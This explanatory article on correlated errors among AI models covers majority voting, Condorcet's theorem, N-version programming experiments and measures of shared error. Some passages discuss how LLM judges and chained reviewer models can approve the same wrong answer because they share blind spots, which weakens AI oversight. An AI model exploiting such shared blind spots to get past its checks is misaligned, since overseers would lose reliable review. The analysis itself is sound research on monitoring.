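# Correlated errors across AI models: do ensembles of different models cancel mistakes or share them?

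## Why combine several AI models, and what could go wrong

A large language model is a computer program that answers questions and carries out tasks by generating text. An ensemble combines several model answers into one. The answers can come from different models or from one model asked repeatedly, and they can be combined by voting, merging the texts, or having one model check what another has written. In each case, people hope the answers will contain different mistakes, so that the good answers can correct the bad ones.

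Ordinary office software already combines AI models. Microsoft's Copilot assistant has a mode called Model Council that gives the same research question to OpenAI's GPT and Anthropic's Claude, keeps both reports, and adds a summary of where they agree and differ. Microsoft promises that users can then choose between the reports "with higher confidence". In another mode, Critique, GPT writes a draft and Claude reviews it. Agreement between the two reports justifies less confidence if GPT and Claude often make the same mistakes.

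### Sampling and voting

A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step it assigns a probability to every token that could come next, picks one and adds it to the text, as *From Tokens To Agents* (2026), a guide for researchers new to the subject, explains. The pick is random, weighted by those probabilities. Practitioners call this sampling and control it with a setting called temperature. In a toy example from *The Token Not Taken* (2026), four candidate tokens have raw scores of 2.5, 1.35, 1.0 and −1.0. The leading token's chance of being picked is about 64% at a temperature of 1, 87% at 0.5 and 45% at 2. At zero the model should always pick the leading token and so repeat itself exactly, though *The Non-Determinism of Small LLMs* (2025) qualifies this with "at least theoretically".

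A model asked the same question twice can give two different answers. The difference may start with a single word. Two lines into a physics problem, for example, the model samples "multiply" where it usually samples "divide", and everything it writes afterwards builds on that mistake. The obvious remedy is to ask several times and take a majority vote, in which the ensemble's answer is the one that more than half of the attempts reach.

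Chen, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Harnessing Multiple Large Language Models*, give a reason for combining models, which is that they differ in design, size, training data and training method. Their survey sorts the methods by when the combining happens. A router can choose a suitable model before any model has answered, several models can pool their token probabilities while they write, or their complete answers can be combined afterwards, for example by a vote. Some combinations are less diverse than others. Two models from one developer, or two built on the same base model, belong to one model family and may well share weaknesses.

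The case for combining models is the "wisdom of crowds" argument, which is much older than language models. Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026) state the argument and its premises in *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*. It assumes that the answers are unbiased, meaning that their errors fall on both sides of the truth and balance out, and independent, meaning that one answer's error carries no information about the next one's. The error of their average then shrinks with the square root of their number, so the average of a hundred answers has a tenth of the error of one. This conclusion follows mathematically from the premises, so the only open question is whether the premises are true of language models.

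### Three models, one question

A multiple-choice question might ask who the mother of King Louis XIII of France was, with the options Catherine de' Medici, Marie de' Medici, Anne of Austria and Marguerite of Valois. The answer is Marie. The three wrong options, called distractors, are plausible because Catherine was the mother of three earlier French kings, Anne was Louis's wife, and Marguerite was his father's first wife.

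Three models might each usually answer correctly but occasionally make a mistake. In one run, the first model confuses wife and mother and picks Anne, but the other two pick Marie, who wins two to one. In another, the first model is right and the second picks Catherine, and Marie wins again. If two models err in the same run, they may well pick different wrong answers, which splits the vote three ways. With no majority, whoever is counting can see that the vote failed and look the answer up.

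Now imagine three other models whose training text mentions Catherine de' Medici far more often than Marie. All three associate the words "Medici", "mother" and "king of France" with Catherine, so all three answer Catherine. Asking them again on another day gives the same result, and so does adding a fourth model trained on the same text. Anyone who judged the two ensembles by their agreement would trust the wrong one, because its vote was unanimous and the correct vote was only two to one.

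The example is invented, but the bias towards famous names is real. *Large Language Models Systematically Favor Popular Options* (Abdallah, Ali and colleagues, 2026) describes a question on which DeepSeek-V2-Lite passed over this same Marie de' Medici for Marguerite of Valois, who is better known by Wikipedia page views.

Unanimous mistakes happen in harder subjects too. *LLMs as a Jury* (2026) describes a panel of four models from different families answering graduate-level science questions. On a question about chemical bond energies, all four answered 1900 kilojoules per mole, while the answer key has 11.44 kilojoules per gram. On a counting problem in mechanics, all four set up the calculation the same way and got 2500 revolutions, while the key has 3536. Whether the chemistry answer is a mistake is debatable, because the two figures are the same quantity in different units. However,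 the person asking wanted it per gram, all four models gave it per mole, as textbooks usually do, and comparing their answers would not have revealed the mismatch.

### Random, systematic and shared error

These examples involve three kinds of error. Random error, which statisticians call variance, is the part of a model's error that changes when someone asks the same question again. Systematic error, which they call bias, is the part that stays the same. Shared error is systematic error that different models have in common. Repetition and voting reduce random error but do nothing about systematic error. If a model's estimates scatter around a figure ten times too high, the average of thirty estimates will also be about ten times too high, though it will vary less than a single estimate.

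An error can be systematic in one model and absent from another. *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From* (Ali, 2026) reports that Llama-3.2-1B, a very small model from Meta, favours certain answer letters. When Ali rotated the options so that each text appeared under a different letter, the model still favoured the same letters. Asking Llama-3.2-1B the same question fifty times would not correct this bias, but two other models would outvote it if they lack the bias and can answer the question correctly.

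A riddle that spread online in early 2026 has examples of every kind. Someone wants to wash their car, and the car wash is 50 metres away. Should they walk or drive? They should drive, since the car has to be there. Wunderlich's *Car Wash Test on 53 leading AI models* put the riddle to each model ten times. OpenAI's GPT-5 said "drive" in seven runs and "walk" in three. This error is largely random, and a vote over a few repeats would usually correct it. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 made a systematic error, saying "walk" all ten times. Claude Opus 4.6, from the same family, and xAI's Grok-4 both said "drive" all ten times. But 33 of the 53 models shared Sonnet's error and said "walk" in every run, mostly reasoning that 50 metres is a short distance and walking saves fuel.

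Whether a vote removes Sonnet 4.5's mistake therefore depends on the other models in the ensemble. On these answers, "drive" wins two to one if Sonnet votes with Opus 4.6 and Grok-4, but "walk" wins three to zero if it votes with GPT-5.2 and any of the Llama models tested. Whether an error counts as shared depends on which models someone chose to group together.

These models are old by now and the riddle is a toy, so the counts are weak evidence about current systems. The test also allowed only two answers, so any two models that got it wrong had to agree. The models' matching reasons are therefore better evidence of a shared error than their matching answers. *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?* (Wu, Xue and colleagues, 2026) attributes the failure to the prominence of "50 meters", which invites a comparison of distances. The models it quotes, Gemini and DeepSeek, make that comparison without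 accounting for the purpose of the trip.

Rewording a prompt can sometimes fix a systematic error that repeating the same prompt cannot. Jo (2026), in *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality*, asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 a version of the riddle 20 times with no further instructions, and the model answered wrongly every time. When the instructions made it set out the situation and the task before answering, it was right in 85% of the trials. So whether an error is systematic depends on how the question is asked.

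Some questions are hard, and weak models of every kind tend to miss them. *Smart Alone, Blind Together* (2026), a study of teams of language models, separates this common difficulty from the errors specific to one model. It concludes that mixing models removes the specific errors but not the common difficulty. Voting among different models therefore helps little on questions where all of them are weak.

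### When nobody combines the answers

Shared errors also matter outside ensembles. In an algorithmic monoculture, many decision-makers rely on the same algorithm. *Picking on the Same Person* (Bommasani, Creel and colleagues, 2022) uses the term more broadly to include reliance on algorithms with shared parts, such as training data. It warns that monoculture could lead to outcome homogenization, in which the same people or groups receive the same bad outcome from every decision-maker, such as a job applicant whom every employer's screening software rejects.

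An ensemble has one owner, who asks one question and combines the replies. In a monoculture, separate institutions each decide about a person, and nobody compares the decisions. A three-model ensemble that takes a majority vote needs two right answers, whereas someone who applies to three employers may need only one of them to say yes. One screening program with different faults can therefore be enough to accept an applicant the others wrongly reject. If all the programs have the same faults, they can all wrongly reject the same applicant, and each employer sees only its own rejection.

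### The two open questions

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) observe in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* that people who combine models often take the benefits of variety for granted. They ask whether the failures of different models stay independent enough to cancel, and whether the failures that remain become more alike as models become more capable.

How useful a second model is as a check on the first depends on how far their errors overlap. Suppose two models each get 10 questions in 100 wrong. If their errors are independent, both will be wrong on about 1 question in 100, and comparing their answers will reveal most of the errors. If they give the same wrong answers to the same 10 questions, the comparison will reveal none. Now suppose both models improve until each gets only 4 questions in 100 wrong. With independent errors, both will be wrong on roughly 1 question in 600.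 With fully shared errors, both will be wrong on the same 4 in 100, and the second model will still be useless as a check.

It is not obvious in advance how better models will affect ensembles. Each model might still make a few errors that the others don't, so ensembles would keep working. Or training might remove those individual errors first and leave the ones that models share because every developer's data and methods lead to the same wrong answer. Each model would then be more accurate, but consulting a second one would help less.

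For safety, the kind of failure can matter as much as the number. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, compare a model's random failures to industrial accidents. Random failures are unpredictable, serve no consistent purpose, and can often be corrected by trying again. Consistent failures look more like the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. The comparison concerns one model at a time, so it leaves open whether a second model would err in the same way. An AI agent that acts in the world can also seldom undo an action and try again, so it needs the second opinion before it sends a payment or deletes a file.

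A second opinion that arrives in time has a good chance of catching failures that are random or peculiar to one model, but it is less likely to catch failures that the models share. Developers often use an LLM judge, a language model that grades the answers of other models, and Kim and colleagues describe how a judge can mark a wrong answer as right because it would have given the same answer itself. Suppose a company has one model write software, another review it and a third grade the review. If all three overlook the same type of flaw, it passes every stage, and the company's records show a series of approvals. Another reviewer with the same blind spot would approve the software too.

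## What probability theory says about voting with correlated errors

The mathematical case for voting dates from 1785, when the French mathematician the Marquis de Condorcet studied majority votes between two options, one of them correct. His jury theorem applies when the votes are independent and every member picks the correct option with the same probability p. As the group grows, the majority's accuracy rises toward 100% if p is above one half and falls if p is below one half.

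If nine voters are each right 70% of the time and their errors are independent, the probability that at least five are right, and so that the majority is right, is 90%. With three such voters, it is 78%. With nine voters who are each right only 40% of the time, it is 27%, so letting one voter decide would be better.

If voters err independently and each is right with probability p > ½, a majority vote becomes more reliable as voters are added. *Multi-agent Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks* (Fortuna and Bertalanič, 2026) gives an upper limit of exp(−2n(p − ½)²) on the probability that a majority of n such voters is wrong. For a hundred voters who are each right 70% of the time, the limit is about 1 in 3,000. A hundred language models with that accuracy are unlikely to do this well by voting, because their errors are not independent.

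### What correlation costs

The cost is easiest to see with numerical estimates. Suppose n models estimate the same quantity. Each error has variance σ² (the average squared distance of the error from its own mean), and any two errors have correlation ρ, which is 0 if they are independent and 1 if they always move together. To find the variance of the average, add up n variances of size σ² and n(n − 1) covariances of size ρσ², and divide by n²:

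variance of the average = σ²[ρ + (1 − ρ)/n]

Only the second term shrinks as n grows. With ρ = 0.25, the variance of the average is always at least a quarter of the variance of a single estimate.

The statistician Leslie Kish expressed the same fact as an effective sample size, which Fortuna and Bertalanič apply to teams of language models. It is the number of independent voters whose average would vary as much as the average of n correlated voters, and it equals n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ). It never exceeds 1/ρ. At ρ = 0.25, nine voters count as three and a hundred count as 3.9, close to the limit of four. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) reports 2.18 effective votes for a panel of nine AI judges.

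When answers are either right or wrong, ρ compares how often two models both err with how often they would if their errors were independent. If each model errs at rate α and both err on the same question at rate c, then ρ = (c − α²)/(α(1 − α)).

ρ can be positive even when the voters have no contact with each other. Suppose they are independent on any given question, and let p_k be a voter's chance of being right on question k, with average p̄ across questions. Then ρ = Var(p_k)/(p̄(1 − p̄)), a result that Fortuna and Bertalanič credit to Boland and Ladha. All of this correlation comes from some questions being harder than others.

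For example, suppose the voters are right 90% of the time on half the questions and 50% of the time on the other half. Their average accuracy is still 70%, and ρ is 0.19. A majority of nine is almost always right on the easy half and right half the time on the hard half, so it scores 75% overall, compared with the 90% expected from Condorcet's theorem. A thousand voters would also score 75%. In the extreme case, every voter is always right on the same 70% of the questions and always wrong on the rest. Then ρ is 1, and voting does not improve accuracy.

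The same example shows that the effective number of votes can mislead. At ρ = 0.19, Kish's formula counts nine voters as about 3.6 independent ones, yet their majority does worse than that of three independent voters who are each 70% accurate, which would score 78%. The formula describes how much an average varies, but a majority's accuracy also depends on how many questions most voters would answer correctly.

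### Shared lean, individual lean and noise

Asking one model again and asking a different model reduce different parts of the error. The error of a single estimate is the sum b + d + ε. The shared lean b is the amount by which all the models miss in the same direction. The individual lean d is the further error a particular model makes every time it is asked this question. The sampling noise ε is the model's random error. Together, b and d make up the model's systematic error, but only b is shared error.

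Assume that the individual leans average out to zero over the population of models, with variance σ_d², that the noise averages out to zero with variance σ_ε², and that all of these terms are independent. Now average S samples from each of M models. The shared lean survives intact, the M individual leans partly cancel, and so do the M × S noise terms:

expected squared error = b² + σ_d²/M + σ_ε²/(MS)

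With b² = 1, σ_d² = 3 and σ_ε² = 6, the formula gives these results:

| What is averaged | Shared lean | Individual lean | Noise | Total | Shared part of total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One answer | 1 | 3 | 6 | 10 | 10% |
| Ten answers from one model | 1 | 3 | 0.6 | 4.6 | 22% |
| One answer from each of ten models | 1 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 1.9 | 53% |
| Ten answers from each of ten models | 1 | 0.3 | 0.06 | 1.36 | 74% |

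Ten answers from one model remove as much noise as one answer from each of ten models, but they don't reduce that model's individual lean, so the squared error stays above 4 however many times the model is asked. Using ten models reduces the error much further, but more than half of what remains is the shared lean, which was only a tenth of a single answer's error.

The assumption of independent leans is generous, because ten models from one family would probably count as fewer than ten.

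Fortuna and Bertalanič measured part of this split on Fermi problems, which ask for the rough size of some quantity. They gave the problems to ten small open-weight models many times. On average, about 87% of a model's squared error stayed the same across samples, so even unlimited repetition could remove only the other 13%. The figure was still 82% after excluding questions with implausible reference answers. This share includes both b and d, so we can't tell from it alone how much a second model would help.

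### Questions that fool every model

Right-or-wrong questions behave similarly. *When Does Combining Language Models Help* (Chen, 2026) analyses a common-shock model, in which all models fail on some of the same questions and err independently on the rest. Suppose every model fails on the same 5% of questions and errs 20% of the time on the other 95%. A single model then errs on 5% + 95% × 20% = 24% of questions. A majority vote of nine models fails on the other 95% only when at least five of them err, which happens just under 2% of the time, so its total error rate is about 6.9%.

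| Models voting | Total error rate | Part of the errors that comes from questions fooling every model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 24% | 21% |
| 3 | 14.9% | 34% |
| 9 | 6.9% | 73% |
| 25 | 5.0% | 99% |

Voting lowers the total error and makes a larger share of the remaining errors systematic. The nine-model ensemble makes far fewer mistakes than one model, but asking it again would fix few of those that remain. The low pairwise correlation in this example (ρ = 0.17) gives little indication of this.

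Unanimity can also mislead. Suppose each question has two options, so that models which are wrong must agree. All nine models are right on about 12.8% of questions and all nine are wrong on 5%. A unanimous vote is therefore wrong 28% of the time, while a split vote is wrong only about 2% of the time, because splits occur only on the ordinary questions. Real questions don't divide so neatly into two types, and on easy questions unanimity would usually mean that the answer is right. Still, someone who checks only the split votes could be checking the ones that are less likely to be wrong.

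### A ceiling on choosing among answers

A majority vote is a crude method. One could instead give better models more weight or use a router, but any method that returns one of the models' answers will be wrong whenever every model is wrong. If β, the all-wrong rate, is the share of questions on which this happens, such a method can be right on at most 1 − β of questions. An oracle, an imaginary selector that picks a correct answer whenever any model gives one, reaches exactly 1 − β.

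Chen acknowledges that this limit was known in older work on combining classifiers. It follows that no selection method can improve on the best single model by more than that model's error rate minus β. In the common-shock example, the best model errs 24% of the time and β is 5%, so selection can gain at most 19 percentage points, and the nine-model majority already gains 17 of them. Someone with a set of graded questions can estimate β before spending anything on a router, by counting the questions that every model gets wrong. Chen found a β of about 5% for 67 recent models on one set of mathematics problems.

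People who combine models more often report the average pairwise correlation, and for three or more models ρ can't determine β. To see why, imagine three models that are each wrong half the time. The first two err independently, like two fair coins, and the third follows one of three rules:

| When the third model errs | All three wrong (β) | Majority wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Independently of the other two | 1/8 | 1/2 |
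| Exactly when one of the other two errs and the other doesn't | 0 | 3/4 |
| Exactly when the other two are both right or both wrong | 1/4 | 1/4 |

Under every rule, each model errs half the time and each pair errs together a quarter of the time, so ρ is 0 and any two models look like independent coin flips. But β differs across the three rows, so no formula can calculate it from individual error rates and pairwise correlations alone. Chen's proof uses the last two rows, and he describes the underlying mathematics as classical.

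The last column, calculated from the same probabilities, shows that a lower β does not always mean a more accurate majority vote. β limits how accurate any method of selecting among the models' answers can be, but a vote may fall far short of that limit. Under the second rule, the three models are never all wrong, so an oracle would always select a correct answer, yet the majority is wrong on three-quarters of questions. Under the third rule, β is at its highest and the majority is most accurate.

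Analysts who have only pairwise data sometimes use a Gaussian copula to estimate how often a larger group of models will all be wrong together. In its simplest form, this method treats each model's errors as the result of one normally distributed factor shared by all the models, plus independent noise. Chen proves that the method fails if the common-shock model is true. It fits two models exactly, but as the group grows, its predicted all-wrong rate falls towards zero, while the true rate in the example above never drops below 5%.

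The ceiling does not apply to a method that can write a new answer. Two estimates of 90 and 110 are both wrong if the truth is 100, but their average is exactly right. In a mixture-of-agents design, an aggregator model reads the proposals and writes the final answer, so it might combine a correct first step from one with correct arithmetic from another. But it can also write a wrong answer when one of the proposals was right. Chen's subtitle includes mixture-of-agents among the methods under the ceiling, but the proposition he proves applies only when the output is one of the members' answers. He also counts debate as covered, which is correct if the debate ends with an answer that some member gave at the start, but not if it ends with a new one.

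### Independent programmers, coinciding mistakes

Software engineers met the same problem in the 1980s. In N-version programming, several people separately write a program from the same specification, all the versions run on each input, and the system uses the majority's output. The idea came from hardware, where spare parts work well because parts wear out separately. Programs fail because of design mistakes rather than wear, and two programmers can make the same mistake.

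*A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software* (Eckhardt and Lee, 1985), a NASA memorandum, proved that programs written by people who never communicate will still have correlated failures unless every input is equally difficult. Let θ(x) be the proportion of all possible programmers whose program would fail on input x. Programs by two randomly chosen programmers both fail on input x with probability θ(x)², so over all inputs the probability that both fail is the average of θ². If their failures were independent, it would be the square of the average of θ. The first quantity exceeds the second by the variance of θ, which is positive whenever some inputs are more difficult than others, so the programs fail together more often than independence predicts.

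Their example uses two similar coins. Each lands tails with probability 0.4 under one condition and 0.6 under another, and the two conditions are equally likely. Each coin lands tails half the time overall, but both land tails with probability 0.26, compared with 0.25 if they were independent. The common-shock model is a more extreme case of the same effect, with θ = 1 on 5% of questions and 0.2 on the rest. In that model, two models err together on 8.8% of questions, compared with 5.8% if their errors were independent.

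Small departures from independence can matter a great deal when the target failure rate is very low. Nobody had yet measured how θ varies in practice, so Eckhardt and Lee worked with invented distributions. In one, the average program fails on 2 inputs in 10,000, and on almost 99% of inputs no program fails at all. Getting the vote's failure rate below one in a billion takes 17 versions, whereas a calculation that assumed independence would call for five. They also showed that voting can reduce the failure rate only so far, because on inputs where more than half of all programmers would err, extra versions make the majority more likely to be wrong. In one of their examples, the system is most reliable with seven versions and gets worse beyond that. They also doubted that a single correlation coefficient could capture all this, and the coin-flip table supports that doubt.

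The theorem concerns averages over randomly chosen versions, so a particular pair of programs can do better, and might even fail on entirely different inputs. The theorem also implies that two language models can err together more often than chance just because some questions are harder than others, so shared errors alone don't show that their training data is the cause.

The main experimental test came a year later. In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, Knight and Leveson (1986) had 27 students, nine at the University of Virginia and 18 at the University of California, Irvine, each write a program from the same specification. The program read simulated radar data and decided whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. Each version had to pass its own set of 200 randomly generated tests. The sets differed so that they would not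 filter out the same faults from every version. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 versions on a million random inputs and compared their outputs with those of a trusted reference program.

Six of the 27 programs never failed, and the worst failed on just under 1% of inputs. Given the programs' individual failure rates, independent failures would have produced about 127 inputs on which two or more programs failed. Knight and Leveson found 1,255, including two on which eight programs failed. The difference is about a hundred standard deviations, so chance is not a plausible explanation.

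Knight and Leveson found 45 faults in the programs, and about half involved more than one program. Four programmers had compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which is correct in pure mathematics but fails in borderline cases on a computer with limited precision. More than one programmer, checking whether three points lie on a line, had allowed for an angle of zero but forgotten 180 degrees. The shared faults appeared in programs from both universities, so a common teacher can't explain them. When Knight and Leveson asked which parts of the task had been hardest, the programmers' replies were "surprisingly similar".

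Supporters of N-version programming, chiefly Algirdas Avizienis of UCLA and his former students, objected that the programming had been casual and the testing inadequate. They argued that a rigorous process would have removed most of the faults. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson answered that their programs failed less often than those in the UCLA experiments that reported failure rates, and that the critics had never tested for independence. They also pointed to a NASA project in which four universities produced 20 programs by a method close to the one the critics recommended, and those programs did not fail independently either.

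One of the objections is still relevant to AI ensembles. Knight and Leveson counted a vote as failed whenever most versions failed, even if their wrong outputs differed. The critics objected that a system gives a wrong result only when the wrong outputs match. Knight and Leveson answered that a missile defence system that returns no decision has also failed. That is fair for missile defence, but the difference between a wrong answer and no answer matters to someone who can look the answer up when three chatbots disagree.

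Voting removed most of the failures in Knight and Leveson's experiment, and they never claimed it was useless. A single version failed on about 700 inputs in a million, and a vote among three versions failed on about 40. If the versions had failed independently at the published rates, the vote would have failed on about one. The debate over correlated faults went on for decades, and in 2005 *An Experimental Evaluation on Reliability Features of N-Version Programming*, by Cai, Lyu and Vouk, still called the topic debatable. Lyu had been one of the original critics.

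AI has since made extra versions cheap. *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026), on the blog Shape of Code, describes a repetition of the experiment by Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, who had coding agents from five vendors write 69 programs from the same missile specification. The programs were in Pascal, Python and Rust, 23 in each. Again there were a million inputs, and again far more coinciding failures than independence predicts:

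| Programs | Expected inputs with two or more failures | Observed |
|---|---|---|
| Students, Pascal (1986) | 127 | 1,255 |
| AI agents, Pascal | 6 | 426 |
| AI agents, Python | 57 | 424 |
| AI agents, Rust | 6 | 424 |

The observed counts for the three languages are nearly identical, which suggests that mostly the same inputs cause errors in each language. However, the programs all address one small problem and came from one specification. Shape of Code notes that people often suspect a common specification contributes to common mistakes, but that no published study seems to have tested this.

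### The convergence hypothesis

Knight and Leveson suggested that so many of their faults may have been common ones because testing catches the mistakes that only one programmer makes and misses those that reflect a difficult part of the problem. The critics' own data offer very weak support for this. In one UCLA experiment, the 82 faults removed before the programs were accepted included one identical pair, and the 11 found afterwards also included one, but these numbers are far too small to settle anything. *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software* later analyzed the trade-off theoretically. Debugging makes each version more reliable but may make the versions less diverse.

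The corresponding claim about AI is that individual error falls faster than common error as models become more capable. Bauer (2026) formalizes this claim in *Three Ceilings*, a working paper on liability for AI-assisted professional services. Let C be the rate of common error and I a model's error rate on everything else. The total error rate is E = C + (1 − C)I, which is the common-shock model again, and the common share of error is κ = C/E. Bauer assumes that κ rises as capability grows.

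Two hypothetical futures start from the earlier example, where C is 5%, I is 20% and the common share is 21%. In both, a single model's error rate falls from 24% to 8.8%.

In the first future the hypothesis is true. Common error falls only from 5% to 4%, while error on the other questions falls from 20% to 5%. The common share rises to 45%, ρ rises from 0.17 to 0.43, and the error of a nine-model majority vote falls from 6.9% to about 4%. In the second, common and individual error shrink in proportion, so the common share stays at 21% and the vote errs on just under 2% of questions. The hypothesis therefore doesn't imply that ensembles get worse, but in the first future the vote has about half the error of a single model, up from less than a third.

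Bauer assumes that κ, the common share, approaches an upper limit at speed δ as capability increases. He says that a finding of δ = 0, meaning the common share does not change, would count against him. He calls the assumption empirical and cites the survey by Kim and colleagues in support, but he does not estimate δ, so the assumption still needs to be tested.

Testing it takes more than checking whether ρ rises. In the second future, ρ rises from 0.17 to 0.19 only because the models have become more accurate, while the common share stays the same. As the coin flips show, pairwise figures also don't determine how often a whole group fails together, so a test has to count the questions that every model gets wrong as well.

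## How to measure whether two models make the same mistakes

Testing the convergence hypothesis requires a measure of shared error that separates shared mistakes from shared correct answers. Raw agreement, which is how often two models give the same answer, rises as models improve, even if their mistakes coincide only by chance, because accurate models agree mostly when both are right. On four-option questions, two models with independent errors agree about a third of the time if each is 50% accurate and about 90% of the time if each is 95% accurate.

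### Agreement when both models are wrong

The simplest fix is to drop every question that either model answered correctly. Kim and colleagues take the questions that both models got wrong and calculate how often the two chose the same wrong option. Models that picked at random among three wrong options would match on a third of these questions. If the number of options k varies, the chance baseline is the average of 1/(k − 1) over these questions.

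On four-option questions from HELM, a public leaderboard run by Stanford, when two models both answered wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong options at random. On a leaderboard run by the company Hugging Face, where most questions have ten options, they chose the same wrong option 42% of the time, compared with 13% at random.

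So when two models are both wrong, they choose the same wrong answer far more often than they would by picking at random. But the figures don't measure how often both models are wrong. If two models were both wrong on only one question in a thousand and chose the same wrong answer, they would score 100%, even though each would be an excellent check on the other.

### Error consistency

Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, introduced a measure of whether two decision-makers fail on the same questions. It uses only whether each answer is right or wrong. Let a₁ and a₂ be the two accuracies, and let c_obs be the share of questions on which both are right or both are wrong. If their errors were independent, that share would be

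c_exp = a₁a₂ + (1 − a₁)(1 − a₂)

and error consistency is the part of the possible excess that actually occurs:

error consistency = (c_obs − c_exp)/(1 − c_exp)

A value of 0 means no more overlap than chance, and 1 means that the two always succeed and fail together. A negative value means that one tends to succeed where the other fails. Geirhos and colleagues compared image-recognition networks with people by having both classify 160 line drawings. The networks' errors overlapped with one another even more than people's errors did, but the overlap between networks and people was close to chance.

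*Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency* (Klein, Meyen and colleagues, 2025) explains error consistency in terms of copying. If two models are equally accurate, and the second copies the first with probability q and otherwise answers independently, their error consistency equals q. A value of 0.5 therefore means that the overlap is as large as if one model had copied half its answers from the other, whether or not any copying took place.

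This reading is unreliable when the models' accuracies differ. If one model is 90% accurate, another is 60% accurate, and the weaker one misses every question the stronger one misses, their errors overlap as much as possible, but error consistency is only 0.29. A low value can therefore mean that the models fail on different questions or just that one is much more accurate than the other.

Very accurate models are also hard to compare. If only one of the two models makes errors, error consistency is 0, and if neither does, it is undefined. Even with a moderate number of errors, the estimate is noisy. In simulations by Klein and colleagues with a true value of 0.5 and 400 questions, the 95% confidence interval was about 0.2 wide, and wider for models close to perfect accuracy. A model that is 97% accurate makes only 12 errors in 400 questions, so a test on which models score almost perfectly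 provides little evidence about whether their errors coincide.

### CAPA

Error consistency counts two wrong answers as agreement even when they are different wrong answers. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, correct this with chance adjusted probabilistic agreement, or CAPA. It also uses the probabilities that the models give to each option. If p₁(o) and p₂(o) are the probabilities that the two models give to option o, then

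observed agreement = average over questions of Σ p₁(o)p₂(o)

where the sum runs over the options. If p̄₁ and p̄₂ are the average probabilities that the models give to the correct option, then

chance agreement = p̄₁p̄₂ + (1 − p̄₁)(1 − p̄₂) × average of 1/(k − 1)

CAPA = (observed agreement − chance agreement)/(1 − chance agreement)

Many commercial models return only an answer. In that case the chosen option gets a probability of 1, the others get 0, and p̄ is the model's accuracy.

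Suppose two models are each 70% accurate on four-option questions and give the same answer to 76% of them. By chance, both would be right on 0.7 × 0.7 = 49% of the questions and would choose the same wrong option on 0.3 × 0.3/3 = 3%. Chance agreement is therefore 52%, and CAPA is (0.76 − 0.52)/(1 − 0.52) = 0.5.

Quite different pairs of models fit this description:

| Out of 1,000 questions | Pair A | Pair B | Pair C |
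|---|---|---|---|
| Both right | 580 | 595 | 700 |
| Both wrong, same answer | 180 | 165 | 60 |
| Both wrong, different answers | 0 | 30 | 240 |
| One right, one wrong | 240 | 210 | 0 |
| Agreement when both are wrong | 100% | 85% | 20% |
| Error consistency | 0.43 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| CAPA | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

Copying half the answers would produce the results in pair B. In pair C the models always fail together, so error consistency is at its maximum, but they give different wrong answers to 240 of the 300 questions they miss. Anyone comparing their answers would notice those 240 failures, but would not expect this from error consistency alone.

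CAPA also doesn't show how often two models give the same wrong answer. When one model is used to check the other, these are the dangerous cases, because the models' agreement hides the error. Pair A has three times as many of them as pair C, but both pairs have a CAPA of 0.5. It's worth reporting the raw counts alongside any summary score.

Using probabilities helps when a model's top options are nearly tied. If one model gives two options 51% and 49% and another gives them 49% and 51%, their top answers differ although their probabilities are nearly identical. But the probabilistic version can also give a model a CAPA of 0 with an exact copy of itself. This happens if the model gives 70% to the correct option and 10% to each of the three others on every question, because answers sampled from the two copies would match no more often than those of independent models. In the terms used for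 single models, all of its error is random. With top answers only, both copies would be right every time and CAPA would be undefined, so figures from the two versions are not comparable.

### Two correlation coefficients

The pairwise error correlation ρ introduced for voting is what statisticians call the phi coefficient when each answer is simply right or wrong. If the models err at rates α₁ and α₂ and both err on a share c of the questions, then

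φ = (c − α₁α₂)/√(α₁(1 − α₁)α₂(1 − α₂))

For equally accurate models, φ is identical to error consistency, so it too is unaffected by which wrong answers the models choose.

The tetrachoric correlation assumes that each model has a hidden, normally distributed score on each question and errs when the score falls below a threshold. It is the correlation between the two models' hidden scores that would produce the observed errors. If two models each miss half the questions, and both miss the same 37.5% of all questions, φ is 0.5 and the tetrachoric correlation is 0.71. If the hidden correlation stays at 0.71 while both models improve, φ falls to about 0.41 when each errs on 10% of questions and about 0.31 when each errs on 2%.

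Neither coefficient is the true one. φ describes the errors that occurred, and the tetrachoric correlation is the correct input for a calculation that assumes hidden normal scores, such as the Gaussian copula. Chen shows what happens when an analyst confuses them. He compared the copula's predictions with the all-wrong rate of his 67 models on mathematics problems, which was 5.2%:

| Correlation fed into the copula | Average value | Predicted all-wrong rate | Actual rate divided by prediction |
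|---|---|---|---|
| φ (incorrect) | 0.53 | 0.16% | 32 |
| Tetrachoric (correct) | 0.78 | 2.1% | 2.5 |

Chen reports that an earlier version of his analysis made this mistake. On a set of programming problems, it would have turned a 3-fold discrepancy into a 17-fold one. The 2.5-fold figure is uncertain because it is based on 17 problems that every model missed, and Chen's 90% interval runs from 1.7 to 3.4. The models fail together more often than the copula predicts, but the difference is modest.

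### Hard questions

Every chance baseline so far assumes that all questions are equally hard, so it counts joint failures caused only by difficulty as excess agreement. *A Statistical Framework for Auditing Behavioral Dependence and Induced Bias* (Kuai, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) introduces a Behavioral Entanglement Index (BEI) meant to remove this effect.

To compare two models, they first estimate the difficulty d of each question as the share of the remaining models that miss it. They leave out the two models under comparison so that their own errors don't affect the baseline. For each model they then fit a curve that gives its chance of failing, p(d), at each level of difficulty. If the two models are independent at a given difficulty, they both fail with probability p₁(d)p₂(d). The index is

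BEI = average over questions of (1 − d)^w × [J − p₁(d)p₂(d)]

where J is 1 if both models fail on the question and 0 otherwise. With w above 0, easy questions count for more, and Kuai and colleagues find that a w of 1 or 2 works best.

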